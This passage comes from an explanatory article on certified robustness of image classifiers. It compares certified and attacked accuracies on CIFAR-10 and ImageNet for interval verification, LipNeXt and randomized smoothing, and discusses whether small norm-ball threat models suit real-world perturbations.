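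Deterministic methods instead compute the range of values each pixel can take as the angle varies, and pass these ranges to a bound-propagation verifier. This introduces looseness before the first layer. If a bright dot moves from one pixel to the next, each pixel's value ranges from 0 to 1, so the ranges also allow images in which both pixels are black or both are fully bright. According to *GSmooth*, the early deterministic methods for geometric transformations performed poorly on realistic datasets.

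### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

The table gives leading results in percent. The ℓ∞ results come from Ladner and colleagues, and the smoothing results come from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025). The smoothing method uses an image generator to remove most of the noise before classifying, and trains the classifier on cases where the generator's errors in estimating the noise are most harmful.

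| Dataset | Budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | Seven-layer network with complete verifier | 83.5 | 66.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Seven-layer network with complete verifier | 57.2 | 35.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.14 | LipNeXt | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.42 | LipNeXt | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Smoothing | 75.2 | 62.8 |
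| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 1.0 | Smoothing | 75.2 | 46.6 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.14 | LipNeXt | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | Smoothing | 79 | 74 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | LipNeXt | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | Smoothing | 79 | 64 |

Smoothing does much better than LipNeXt on ImageNet, but its certificates are probabilistic. Hedayatnia and colleagues also tested only 100 ImageNet images, which gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Even so, their result is a clear improvement on the 49% that Cohen and colleagues certified on ImageNet in 2019 at a radius of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues tested 500 images, and a smoothing method from 2019 had a slightly higher reported accuracy (63.4%) at the same radius.

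The ImageNet budgets are also small when spread over the whole image. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 divided evenly among all 150,528 values changes each by a third of a colour step. The usual ℓ∞ test on ImageNet lets every value change by up to four steps, and an ℓ2 guarantee would need a radius of about 6.1 to cover all such changes. At a radius of 3, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified an accuracy of only 29%. Smoothing is therefore far from certifying the robust accuracy of about 62% that the best networks reach under the ℓ∞ test.

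On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the table is 35.5%, while the best robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.3%. The verifier left only 1.3% of the images undecided for the certified network, so that network's true robust accuracy is at most 36.8%, and loose bounds do not explain the gap. Training for certification substantially lowers the network's accuracy, even on unaltered images. The networks that do best under attack may be nearly as robust as they seem, but nobody has proved it. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that all the recent leading methods of certified training rely on interval bounds, so they favour networks for which these usually loose bounds are tight.

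The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is narrower for ℓ2 budgets. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, smoothing reaches a certified accuracy of 62.8%. The adversarially trained network in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments reaches 70.9% under attack, which was not a record.

Larger networks and more training data both improve certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues scaled LipNeXt to two billion parameters on ImageNet and still saw gains. Their best CIFAR-10 network also used synthetic images. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified accuracy by about five percentage points, so at that rate a gain of 20 points would require 16 times as much data.

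### Is a small ball the right threat?

Critics object that real perturbations, whether deliberate or accidental, rarely stay within a small norm ball. A sticker on a traffic sign changes a few pixels a lot, and a slight turn of the camera changes nearly all of them. Shifting the striped image described earlier by one pixel produces a change more than 50 times the largest ℓ2 budget in the table. Some perturbations within the budget also change what an image shows, so a certificate can guarantee that the network keeps an answer that is no longer correct.

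Defenders of norm-ball certificates can reply that robustness within the ball is a minimum requirement. If tiny changes to the pixels can alter a network's answer, the network is unreliable against any attacker who can make those changes. A precisely defined set of inputs also lets researchers prove guarantees and compare methods, and bound propagation does not require the set to be a ball around a photograph. For example, one long-standing VNN-COMP benchmark uses networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. These networks have only five inputs, and the properties to prove cover whole ranges of flight conditions.

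This reply is convincing for systems with a few measured inputs, but less so for photographs, because nobody has a formal description of every picture of a stop sign. One benchmark in the competition uses an image generator to define the set of sheared versions of a handwritten digit, so the proof covers only the shears the generator can produce. Another benchmark uses realistic indoor scenes and checks whether a small network's answer stays the same when the camera moves. Its typical tolerances are a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees.
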